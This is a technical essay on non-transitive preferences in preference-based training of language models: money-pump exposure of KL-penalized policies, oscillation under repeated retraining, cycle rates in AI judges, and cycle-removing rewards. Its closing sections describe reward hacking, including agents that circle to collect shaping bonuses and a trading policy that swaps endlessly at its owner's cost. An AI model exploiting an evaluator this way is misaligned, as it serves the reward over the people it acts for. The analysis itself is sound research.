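policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(P(y beats opponent) / β) / Z

This example uses a uniform reference policy, an opponent that picks either option at random, and β = 0.1, so the formula multiplies each chance of winning by 10. (Halpern and colleagues use β for the multiplier itself, so their β would be 10.) On the menu {A, B}, picking A wins with probability (1/2 + 2/3)/2 = 7/12 and picking B wins with probability 5/12. The odds of picking A are exp(10 × 1/6), or about 5.3 to 1, so the policy picks A about 84% of the time. The gap of 1/6 is the same whatever the opponent does, so the policy also picks A about 84% of the time at the equilibrium of the penalized game.

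By symmetry, the policy picks B over C and C over A equally often. A trader who hands it A and offers C, then B, then A again will see it accept all three swaps with probability 0.841³, or about 60%. The result varies with the strength of the penalty:

| β | Accepts each swap | Completes the loop | Completes the loop in reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 16% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 34% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 84% | 60% | 0.4% |
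| 0.05 | 97% | 90% | under 0.01% |

A policy that chose at random would complete the loop 12.5% of the time in either direction, so at β = 0.1 offering the swaps in reverse order would easily distinguish the trained policy from a random one. The 60% figure also applies only if the trader makes just three offers. A trader who can repeat refused offers will eventually get the policy round the loop, after about 3.6 offers on average.

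So far, the policy has not had to pay a fee. If the training menus include fees, and a share p of the judges would still pay the fee to get A instead of B, the same calculation gives an acceptance rate of σ((p − 1/2)/β). At β = 0.1, a fee that reduces the majority from 67% to 55% reduces the acceptance rate from 84% to 62%. The policy pays more than half the time whenever most of the judges would pay. If the training menus never include fees, the derivation doesn't determine how the policy will respond to them.

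This result depends little on the game, since training on a scalar reward also gives the policy the cycle when each pair is a separate question. A Bradley-Terry score fitted to each two-option menu would be log 2 higher for the winner than for the loser, and at β = 0.1 the policy would pick the winner 99.9% of the time.

All these figures come from a derivation that assumes exact optimization, a separate reward for each choice, and a policy that can set its probabilities on each menu independently. A real network uses the same weights for every menu, so what it learns on {A, B} could affect what it does on {C, A}. It might learn the cycle imperfectly, or learn a ranking that gets two of the three menus right.

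### A policy that revises the answer it sees

Pásztor and colleagues propose a method that comes closer to producing a policy whose choice depends on the answer it currently has. They replace the simultaneous game with one where the players take turns. A Leader writes an answer, and a Follower reads it and tries to write one that beats it. On the panel, the Follower's best reply to A is C, its best reply to C is B, and its best reply to B is A, so feeding the Follower its own replies takes it around the whole cycle.

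With a KL penalty, the Follower's policy has the same exponential form, except that the opponent is now the answer it was just shown. Under the assumptions used above, with β = 0.1 and all three answers available, it moves to the next answer in the cycle about 82% of the time, repeats the current answer 15% of the time and moves backwards 3% of the time. It takes three steps forward in a row, completing the cycle, about 54% of the time. So a policy can cycle even when it can choose any of the three answers, as long as its reward depends on beating the one it was just shown.

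Pásztor and colleagues present this as an advantage. If a user's favourite is A and they can keep asking for new drafts, an unpenalized Follower is certain to produce A within three drafts. Three independent draws from the uniform mixture would include A only 70% of the time. The user loses nothing by going through the cycle because the earlier drafts are still available. An agent that paid for each swap and gave up its previous holding would be in the dean's money pump.

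Pásztor and colleagues also trained such a Follower, using a language model with half a billion parameters. Their preference model treated five qualities of an answer, such as correctness and brevity, as five voters. When they compared 20 answers to each test prompt, the majority preferences contained a cycle on 57% of the prompts. The preference model favoured the Follower's revision over the Leader's original 60.5% of the time, so the Follower learned to beat the answer it was given under an evaluator with many cycles. That is the behaviour that would take it round a loop. But in their main experiments, Pásztor and colleagues did not check whether repeated revision leads back to an earlier answer. Neither those experiments nor those of Munos and colleagues involved training a policy on two-option menus and then offering it a loop of swaps.

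## Repeated retraining on the policy's own outputs

Developers often train a policy in rounds. The current version writes answers, judges compare them, and the comparisons are used to train the next version. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this process may never settle if the judges' preferences are cyclic. Each version shifts towards an answer that beats the previous favourite, so the policy keeps cycling through the same answers.

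### The loop

Chen and colleagues study Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of Direct Preference Optimization that works with win probabilities directly and doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry model. Each round has an exact solution:

next policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(β × P(y beats a comparison answer)) / Z

This is the best response to a fixed opponent from Nash learning, where the opponent is the comparison answers. Here β is the strength of the update, the reciprocal of the KL penalty's weight, so a penalty weight of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10.

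Two more settings control how the current policy feeds back into its own training. The current policy generates a share λ of the comparison answers, and the rest come from a fixed source such as an older model. The weight α controls how closely the reference policy follows the current one. At α = 0 the reference never changes, at α = 1 it is always the latest version, and in between it is a weighted geometric average of the latest version and the original reference.

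Take a symmetric cycle of three answers, where each beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and let the original reference and the fixed source both be uniform. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time then reproduces itself exactly. But Chen and colleagues prove that any small departure from this equilibrium grows into an oscillation if

α² + (aβλ)²/3 > 1

On the three-judge panel, a is 1/6. If α = 0.9, oscillation starts once β × λ exceeds about 4.5. At β = 10, this happens when the policy writes more than about 45% of the comparison answers. With a fixed reference, the threshold rises to about 10.4, so at β = 10 even a policy that writes all the comparison answers returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance. At α = 1, the equilibrium is unstable no matter how weak the updates are.

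### Why the policy circles

Suppose the current version writes A slightly more often than B or C, which are equally common. C wins more than half of its comparisons because it beats A, while B wins fewer than half because it loses to A. A wins exactly half, since it meets B and C equally often. The update therefore makes C more common and B less common, but doesn't reduce A. When C becomes the most common answer, the next updates favour B, and after that A.

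The win rates push the policy at right angles to its displacement from the equilibrium. In each round, the fixed reference shrinks the displacement to α times its length, and the push adds a perpendicular component aβλ/√3 times the original length. By Pythagoras, each round multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by α² + (aβλ)²/3, which is the left side of the instability condition.

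Here is what the formula gives for the panel with α = 0.9 and β × λ = 5, starting from a policy that writes A 40% of the time:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| 9 | 31% | 41% | 28% |
| 13 | 42% | 29% | 29% |

The favourite changes from A to C to B and back to A, the same order in which the dean sold his contracts. The swings grow slowly until the pull toward the fixed reference balances the push away from it. One full cycle takes about 13 rounds, so a developer who stopped after four would see the favourite change once and have no reason to suspect a cycle.

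Fitting a single score in each round doesn't prevent this. When the policy writes C more often, B gets the highest Bradley-Terry score, and if the policy then writes more B, the next fit favours A. Chen and colleagues find the same qualitative behaviour for Direct Preference Optimization. On the panel, the cycling starts at a lower β × λ with fitted scores than with win rates, because near a tie the scores move four times as fast. At α = 0.9, the threshold falls from about 4.5 to about 1.1.

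Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence for IPO from any starting policy and for any preferences, cyclic or not:

α + (βλ/2) × ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1

The norm ‖P − 1/2‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of winning margins can stretch a vector, and for a symmetric three-way cycle it equals a√3. On the panel with α = 0.9, the condition requires β × λ to be below about 0.7. Between 0.7 and 4.5, the policy returns to the equilibrium after a small disturbance, but neither result covers a policy that starts far away. With K possible answers, the norm is at most (K − 1)/2, so a developer who doesn't know the preferences can use that bound instead. A language model has so many possible answers that the bound is too strict to be useful unless nearly all pairs are tied.

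A developer can stabilize the loop by making weaker updates, using more comparison answers from a fixed source, or keeping the reference closer to the original model. All three also slow learning where the preferences are consistent.

### A simulation on human scores

Chen and colleagues tested the loop on preferences built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people scored model-written responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 sets of four responses to the same prompt. For each pair within a set, they picked one of the five criteria at random and turned the difference between the two scores into a preference probability. A response that scored one point higher on that criterion had a 73% chance of being preferred.

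This gave 118 cyclic matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, in which the responses have a consistent ranking and each beats those far below it at least as clearly as those closer to it. Chen and colleagues ran the update formula for 3,000 iterations on each of these matrices and left out the rest.

On the cyclic matrices, the policy's probabilities varied more over time, on average, as α or β × λ increased. The amount of variation differed widely between matrices, as expected if each has its own threshold. On the strongly transitive matrices, higher settings made the policy collapse almost entirely onto the top-ranked response.

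Chen and colleagues also tested one cyclic matrix and one transitive matrix with noisy preferences, replacing each probability with the average of five simulated votes. The policies still converged, collapsed or oscillated under broadly the same conditions, though the timing and size of the swings varied from run to run.

These simulations used matrices and did not train a language model. The "policy" was a list of four probabilities, which the formula updated exactly. A real network would share parameters between prompts and learn from a limited number of samples, and its training would stop well short of 3,000 rounds.

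The cycles are also somewhat artificial, because they come from switching criteria between pairs. Any single criterion would have ranked the four responses consistently. The higher score counted as a win even for complexity and verbosity, which aren't obviously good things to have more of. Even with this construction, only 1.6% of the sets were cyclic. The experiment is good evidence that oscillation doesn't need a perfectly symmetric cycle, but weak evidence about how often oscillation would occur with real judges.

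### A cycle across versions

Each version of the policy is still one fixed set of probabilities, and the loop never trained it on choices between two options, so nothing in the loop makes any single version's choices cyclic. To someone who uses only one version, the result looks more like arbitrary tie-breaking, because the option that version favours depends on when the developer stopped training.

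Someone who uses successive versions could still lose money. Suppose a company lets an agent choose between suppliers A, B and C, and upgrades the agent whenever a new version comes out. If each version cancels the existing contract and pays a fee to sign with its own favourite, the company can pay three fees and end up with its original supplier, even if no single version makes an inconsistent choice. But the versions have to differ enough to change the agent's choice, and each must prefer its favourite to the existing supplier by more than the fee. The swings in the table are much too mild to produce this reliably.

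### When an opponent can profit

An opponent who knows how a player updates can do better than wait for the player's favourite to change. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, work out when such an opponent can cause unlimited losses to a player with a very simple updating rule. Two players repeatedly play a symmetric game. One, the imitator, copies the other's last action if it earned strictly more than the imitator's own, and otherwise repeats its own previous action. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's starting action, and tries to maximize its own total payoff minus the imitator's. Duersch and colleagues call imitation subject to a money pump if this difference can grow without limit.

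Whether imitation can be pumped depends on the relative payoff, which is the player's payoff minus the opponent's. The theorem is that, in a game with finitely many actions, imitation can be pumped exactly when the game of relative payoffs is a generalized rock-paper-scissors game, meaning that it contains a set of actions in which every action loses to another action in the set.

For one direction, suppose such a set exists and the imitator starts inside it. The opponent plays whatever beats the imitator's current action, the imitator copies it, and the opponent then plays the action that beats that one. On the three-judge panel, an opponent facing A plays C, then B, then A. If the payoff is the chance of winning the comparison, the opponent's payoff exceeds the imitator's by 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 in every round.

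For the other direction, suppose the opponent's lead grows without limit. The opponent never needs to play an action that fails to win, because the imitator ignores such actions and the opponent could have skipped to the next winning one. With finitely many actions, an endless series of wins must contain a loop, and the actions in that loop form the required set. A game with only two actions has no such loop, so the opponent can gain at most the largest payoff difference from a single round.

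The set doesn't have to include every action. If a fourth answer beats A, B and C, the equilibrium policy from Nash learning always writes it. An imitator that starts with A can still be pumped, because the opponent never plays the fourth answer and so the imitator can't copy it. An updating rule that learns only from the answers its opponent plays can therefore be exploitable even when a safe answer exists.

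Retraining is usually more gradual than imitation, which limits the losses. In *No Coin Left Behind*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study a family of learning rules that includes exponential weights. The IPO loop follows this rule at α = 1 if an opponent supplies all the comparison answers. Their opponent knows the payoffs and the learning rule. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who always mixes the three actions equally gains nothing, but one who alternates between actions can gain an amount of order ηT over T rounds, where η is the learner's step size. Smaller steps therefore reduce the loss per round. If the learner sets η in proportion to 1/√T, the total loss grows only as √T and the average loss per round goes to zero.

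That protection depends on one player's gain being the other's loss. For more general games, *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) proves that an opponent playing against popular learning rules can sometimes keep gaining a fixed amount more per round than it could by committing to its best fixed strategy. This can happen when the learner has three actions but not when it has two.

The ordinary retraining loop has no such opponent, because the comparison answers come from the policy and a fixed source. The results become relevant if an outsider can choose some of those answers, for instance because the developer collects comparisons against a rival's model. Even then, the outsider only wins comparisons and would need some way to turn those wins into money.

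### Making the last version settle

Averaged over a full cycle, the policy in the table writes each answer about a third of the time, although none of the versions shown does. Many convergence guarantees for Nash learning are about this average. In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) train a policy against a population that can include its own earlier versions, partly because they think training against a single opponent causes oscillation. Their guarantee is still for the average policy, as is the one Huang and colleagues give for their training method. To deploy the average, a developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each prompt. Most would rather deploy the last version, so they need that version itself to converge, which theorists call last-iterate convergence.

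The rotation arises because each version is trained against the previous one, which is out of date by the time the new version is ready. Several methods correct for this by training each update against an estimate of the next policy.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) uses a trial step. The method updates the policy provisionally and measures win rates against the provisional policy. It then goes back to the original policy and uses those win rates to make the real update. With the push from the table and no fixed reference, an ordinary update increases a small displacement by about 11% per round, while the trial-step update reduces it by about 9%. Zhou and colleagues prove that the last version of the policy converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per round. It also converges to the equilibrium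 of the original game, but more slowly.

Another approach is to extrapolate from recent rounds. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that such a method converges without a KL penalty, after an initial phase, if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. The panel meets this condition. But a language model can always write something bad, and adding one answer that loses to all the others violates the condition, because every equilibrium gives that answer zero probability.

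Both proofs treat the policy as a table of probabilities. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) allow for policies with shared parameters, such as neural networks, but need further assumptions about how the parameters affect the outputs. They prove that an online version of IPO converges if the KL penalty is strong enough, and warn that it may be unstable otherwise. To address this, they add a second anchor that follows the policy slowly.

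This is consistent with the finding that a moving reference makes the loop less stable, because in the theoretical version the second anchor stays still while the policy goes through many updates against itself. By the time the anchor moves, the policy is close to a best response to its current self, not to an old version. With the same push as before, an exact step of this kind would reduce a small displacement by about 10%. The practical version, Nash Prox, approximates the slow anchor with a running average of past policies.

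Convergence also depends on the policy finding answers that beat its usual ones. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which the number of samples a standard iterative method needs to get close to equilibrium grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. The part of the bound that depends on the penalty weight w is e^(1/(4w)), which is about 12 at w = 0.1 and about 70 billion at w = 0.01. The method learns only from answers the policy already tends to write, so it can miss a rare answer that would beat them. Nan and colleagues remove the exponential dependence by adding a second policy that searches for opponents in poorly explored parts of the game.

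The evidence from trained language models is less direct. Zhou and colleagues report higher win rates than earlier methods after the same number of passes through the data, and Tiapkin and colleagues report competitive results for Nash Prox. Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a practical version of their method, which outperformed the other methods they tried on several benchmarks. These results suggest that the methods are practical, but a policy can win more comparisons on average while its most likely answer still changes from round to round on the prompts with cycles. A more direct test would save every version of the policy and track how often each one writes A, B and C.

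## Reinforcement learning from an AI judge whose comparisons cycle

The retraining results so far come mostly from formulas and small preference matrices. *Voting with the Graph* trains full language models on comparisons from an AI judge, which sometimes form cycles, and tests several ways of turning those comparisons into a reward. It treats the cycles as random mistakes and removes them before the policy receives any reward.

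### How often AI judges cycle

The paper measures the cycle incidence rate, which is the share of prompts where a judge's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The judge compares every pair among four answers to each prompt, and ties cannot be part of a cycle. On RewardBench2, a benchmark for judges and reward models, the rate is between 5% and 9%. It is 5.0% for GPT-5.2, 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and 6.7% for Qwen3-32B, the judge used for training, with its main prompt. A judge that decided every comparison by coin toss, with no ties, would have a rate of 62.5%, because 40 of the 64 possible results of six comparisons contain a cycle.

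A judge can also lower its cycle rate by declaring more ties. When the prompt told Qwen3-32B to declare a tie whenever in doubt, its cycle rate fell to 2.3%, but its accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 82% to 86% under the other three prompts used in training.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use an older measure that counts the cyclic triples. If there are n answers, no ties, and w is the number of comparisons an answer wins, then

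cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all answers

The first term counts all triples. A triple without a cycle has exactly one answer that beats the other two, so the second term counts the triples without cycles.

Published rates vary widely because they measure different things. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, gives violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, but this is the share of answers that belong to a non-transitive group. It also compares seven answers per question and counts a verdict as a tie if it changes when the two answers swap places. If a judge prefers A to B but ties C with both, all three answers count as non-transitive, although they would not add to the cycle incidence rate.

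### Win rates as rewards

*Voting with the Graph* mainly uses an optimizer called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable. The size of the push depends on the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The simplest reward is the answer's win rate within its group. Suppose a group has four answers, where A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A, B and C win two comparisons each and D wins none. The advantages are +0.58 for A, B and C and −1.73 for D, so training pushes the policy away from D and doesn't distinguish between the others. In general, if the judge declares no ties, at least two answers in a group have equal win counts exactly when the group contains a cycle.

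The tie among A, B and C depends on each appearing once. Suppose the policy already favours A, so a group contains two versions of A along with B and C, and the judge ties the two versions. C now wins twice and B once, while each version of A wins once and ties once. Training therefore pushes the policy toward C and away from B, and this same push makes a repeatedly retrained policy rotate. The algorithm also resets the reference policy to the current policy at the start of each iteration, which makes the equal mixture of A, B and C unstable in the idealized retraining loop. However, real answers seldom fall into three recurring types, and a short training run might end before any rotation became visible.

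### Deleting a verdict

The method that *Voting with the Graph* proposes, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), deletes verdicts until no cycle remains. Each answer's reward is then its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts. In the group above, deleting C's win over A gives:

| Answer | Wins before deletion | Advantage | Wins minus losses after deletion | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
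| A | 2 | +0.58 | 2 | +1.07 |
| B | 2 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.53 |
| C | 2 | +0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | −1.73 | −3 | −1.60 |

Deleting A's win over B instead would put B first, C second and A third. Deleting B's win over C would put C first. The judge's verdicts give no reason to prefer any of these deletions over the others.

TCR aims to delete as few verdicts as possible. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so the method approximates it by building a ranking and deleting every verdict that contradicts it. To build the ranking, it places unbeaten answers at the front and winless answers at the back. When there are neither, it takes the answer with the most wins minus losses. In this group D goes last, but A, B and C are tied, so which one it takes first depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the program lists the answers. Ties like this are broken arbitrarily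 and separately in every group. Averaged over the three possible deletions, A, B and C each score 1, so the deletion only adds noise to the signal that win rates already gave.

The argument for TCR is stronger in larger groups. In the paper's illustration, the true order of five answers is A, B, C, D, E, and the judge makes one mistake by preferring E to B. Every cycle includes that verdict, and deleting it is the only single deletion that removes all the cycles. Deleting it also restores the right order, whereas win counts tie B with C and D with E. So the other verdicts can be enough to identify the wrong one. But when there is only one mistake, this works only if at least two answers lie between the misjudged pair in the true order. In a group of four, that means the judge preferred the worst answer to the best. The shortcut can also go wrong in the five-answer example, because B and C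 are tied once it has placed A. If it takes C next, it discards the correct verdict that B is better than C.

Deleting cycles within a group doesn't stop rotation between rounds either. In the group with two versions of A, TCR deletes B's win over C, and after normalization the advantages are the same as with win rates.

### What the training runs establish

The main experiments trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with a related optimizer, GSPO. Both used 1,000 user queries from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and Qwen3-32B as the judge. Each method was run with five random seeds. The table gives Qwen3-14B's results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers. The ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

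| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Win rate, cycles left in | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Delete a random verdict from each cycle | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse a random verdict in each cycle | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR beats plain win rates by 1.3 points. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.67, and a t-test gives a p-value of about 0.09 before any correction for multiple comparisons. The difference between TCR and HodgeRank is only 0.4 points.

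Comparing HodgeRank with win rates indicates how noisy the results are. HodgeRank finds the scores whose differences best fit the verdicts by least squares. When the judge compares every pair, these scores are proportional to wins minus losses, so they produce exactly the same advantages as win rates if a tie counts as half a win. Yet the HodgeRank runs scored 0.9 points higher than the win-rate runs. Unless the two methods handled ties differently enough to matter, most of this gap must be chance, and the gap is more than two thirds the size of TCR's lead.

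TCR also changes very little of the training signal. In a group without cycles, it deletes nothing and gives the same advantages as win rates. At a cycle rate of 6.7%, only about one group in fifteen would receive different rewards. The rate during training may well have been higher, because answers from a single policy tend to be close in quality and larger groups contain more cycles. Even then, the whole effect on the benchmark must come from the groups with cycles.

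Some evidence suggests that TCR has a small real benefit. In the comparison of judge prompts in *Voting with the Graph*, the main prompt scores 50.6 with win rates and 51.8 with TCR. Both scores are about a point lower than in the table, but the gap is almost unchanged. TCR is also ahead by 0.8 to 1.7 points with the other three prompts, and by 0.6 points on Qwen3-8B. The clearest difference is on the first turn of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, where Qwen3-14B scores 8.06 with TCR and 7.58 with win rates. It's hard to attribute this difference to removing cycles, though, because a reward that scores each answer separately, without comparisons, reached 7.93.

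Another weakness of Arena-Hard is that it compares every model with a fixed baseline. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models against each possible baseline on a similar benchmark, AlpacaEval. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. In one example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. A consistent judge would have given GPT-4-Turbo 68% against Claude as well, but GPT-4-Turbo got 72%. The choice of baseline probably matters less when comparing versions of the same model, but a lead of 1.3 points against one baseline may not hold against another.

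### Are the cycles random error?

TCR relies on the assumption that most cycles are mistakes that contradict a true ranking. *Voting with the Graph* acknowledges that TCR could discard valid preferences if the judge's cycles are genuine. The paper supports the assumption with simulations of 8 to 12 answers, where each verdict had a 10% to 30% chance of being wrong. In these simulations, 85% of the verdicts that TCR's shortcut deleted were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. But the simulations generate errors independently, so they can't show that a real judge's errors are independent.

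Most of the judge's errors seem to fit a consistent but wrong ranking of the answers. Such errors create no cycles, so deleting cycles can't remove them. The judge, Qwen3-32B, is wrong in about 14% of the comparisons used to measure its accuracy. If errors on all pairs were independent and equally likely at that rate, about 34% of four-answer groups would contain a cycle. The observed share is 6.7%, which corresponds to an independent error rate of only about 2.3%. This calculation is rough because it ignores ties and the fact that errors are more likely between similar answers.

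The paper also cites the poor result from reversing verdicts as evidence of random error, arguing that reversal would have worked better if the judge held definite but mistaken beliefs. But reversal scored only 0.6 points below win rates, well within the noise. It also reversed verdicts at random, so it would often have reversed correct ones whatever caused the cycle.

Position bias is a better-documented cause. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from three similar models in both orders. On 217 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, its preference in all three pairs stayed the same when the answers swapped places. Its preferences were non-transitive on one of these 217 instructions, compared with 67 of the remaining 588. Excluding violations that involve near-ties reduces the 67 to 22 and doesn't change the single case.

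Position bias is systematic, so a judge asked again with the answers in the same order will tend to give the same verdict. Whether the bias causes cycles depends on how the developer orders the answers in each pair. Suppose a judge always picks the answer shown first. If each pair drawn from A, B and C is shown in alphabetical order, the verdicts rank A above B and B above C, with no cycle. If the order is chosen at random for each pair, a quarter of triples are cyclic on average. A judge that ignores the content of the answers can therefore still have a low cycle rate.

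Position affected the verdicts of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge in the same study, on more than 96% of instructions. Its non-transitivity rate was 21% to 23%, compared with 4% to 8% for GPT-4-Turbo. Excluding near-ties also lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate, to at most 2%. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate without near-ties was 2.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that averaging over both orders cancelled GPT-3.5-Turbo's position bias and left other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers, which rank answers consistently.

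Position bias can't be the only cause of the cycles. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason before deciding, the order of the answers affected its judgments on fewer instructions, but the number of instructions with non-transitive preferences rose from 68 to 153. A few cycles also remained when the order changed. The highest count was 10 among 181 instructions where order didn't affect the judgments, when the judge reasoned, used a checklist and could declare ties. Xu and colleagues attribute such cases to hidden criteria that conflict when answers are close in quality.

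Yu and colleagues point out that criteria such as rigour, vividness and richness can conflict in the same way as the three judges on the panel. A single judge that prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three criteria can produce the same cycle every time. The main judge prompt in *Voting with the Graph* has five criteria, weighted from 10% to 30%. A judge could cycle if it compared two answers on each criterion and preferred the one whose winning criteria had more total weight, but not if it scored each answer on every criterion and added up the weighted scores.

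Chawla and colleagues found that noise around a single ranking can't explain models' inconsistent choices, even when they kept the wording and order of each comparison fixed. This is also evidence against random error. But their tasks compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives, and their measure also counts inconsistencies too mild to form a cycle, so the result doesn't show how many of Qwen3-32B's cycles are random.

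A developer could estimate that share by running the judge again on the cyclic groups, in the same order and in the reverse order, and counting how many cycles recur. Consistency within one run doesn't show whether cycles will recur because, as Pokharel and colleagues point out, a judge could produce the same cycle in every run. In their tests on prioritizing homeless households and emergency patients, Llama was the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs.

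### What the trained models choose

*Voting with the Graph* uses benchmarks in which other models judge the quality of the trained policies' answers, so it does not measure whether the policies' own choices cycle. A policy could do better on these benchmarks with or without acquiring preference cycles, and it could also do better by learning to please AI judges in general. Testing for cycles would require offering each trained policy pairs of options, then comparing the choices of policies trained with cycles left in the judge's comparisons to those of policies trained with the cycles removed.

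Yu and colleagues come closer, though they trained judges by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on its verdicts. Some judges learned from all the verdicts, and others from the roughly 80% left after a filter removed those that conflicted with a consistent ranking. When the judge had learned from all the verdicts, 64.3% of new answers were in non-transitive groups, compared with 50.5% when it had learned from the filtered ones. Removing 20% of the verdicts at random gave results much like those from the full set, so the smaller amount of data doesn't explain the improvement. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar drop, from about 61% to 48%.

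This is evidence that inconsistent training verdicts can affect the trained model's choices. It is weaker evidence that the model inherits particular cycles, because Yu and colleagues did not check whether the new judges cycled in the same direction as Qwen2.5-Max. The filter also removed at least one of the two verdicts whenever Qwen2.5-Max changed its preference with the order of the answers, so the new judges may have learned less position bias. That would lower the measured non-transitivity even if they had never learned a cycle. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's measured non-transitivity was already 81.5% before any fine-tuning, and training on even the unfiltered verdicts reduced it, so the inconsistent verdicts did not create the problem.

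## Policies that exploit the evaluator

A policy can also exploit an inconsistent evaluator while its own choices stay consistent. This can happen when the policy is rewarded for changes, such as each improvement on the previous draft, rather than for the final result. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered this problem long before anyone trained language models on preferences.

### Paying for progress

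In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because every circle included a stretch that led towards the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing agent that also went round in circles.

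Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a row of four positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and the last move, into the goal, gives 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move forward. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If future rewards count as much as present ones, the agent can collect more than 100 this way without ever reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every move back fixes this, because going forward and back then gives a total of −2, as it did before the bonus.

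Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe in general. Their result uses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in. A potential-based bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A reward that arrives n steps later counts γⁿ times as much as an immediate one. Ng and colleagues proved that adding a bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal.

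The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Around a loop from A to C to B and back to A, the bonuses are

(Φ(C) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(B) − Φ(C)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves only the two ends of the route. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give the total over T steps as

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

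If the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. The policy doesn't affect its first state. Every endless route therefore gives the same total bonus, whether or not it cycles.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus that depends on the transition can make a bad policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Jenner and colleagues show that partial knowledge often doesn't help. Even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, only potential-based bonuses are always safe, as long as the agent might be able to choose between the remaining moves.

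Checking whether a bonus sums to zero around every loop is close to the cycle-sum test for Bradley-Terry scores, because a bonus that fails the check can't be written as a difference in potential. But a reward model fitted to cyclic votes removes the cycle, while a reward for changes gives the policy an incentive to go around it.

### Getting paid to go round

Suppose a policy trades on behalf of its owner and holds one of the three-judge panel's options. In each round it can keep that option or swap it for another. The evaluator gives a reward of 1 for each swap the majority approves (A to C, C to B and B to A). Each swap carries a fee of 0.1 in the same units as the reward, and the discount factor is 0.9.

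A policy that swaps in every round earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 each time. Circling forever is therefore worth

0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9² × 0.9 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9

Standing still earns 0 and no single round can earn more than 0.9, so circling is optimal. This policy pays the trader 0.3 on every lap. After ten laps, the trader has collected 3 units and the owner has the option they started with.

The trader can charge much more than this. With a fee of f, circling is worth 10(1 − f), which is positive for any fee below 1. At a fee of 0.95, the optimal policy still circles, and each lap costs the owner 2.85.

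The policy gains 2.7 by its own reward on every lap at the original fee, so unlike Gustafsson's academic, it has no reason to regret the trades. A developer who watches only the reward during training will see a steady improvement.

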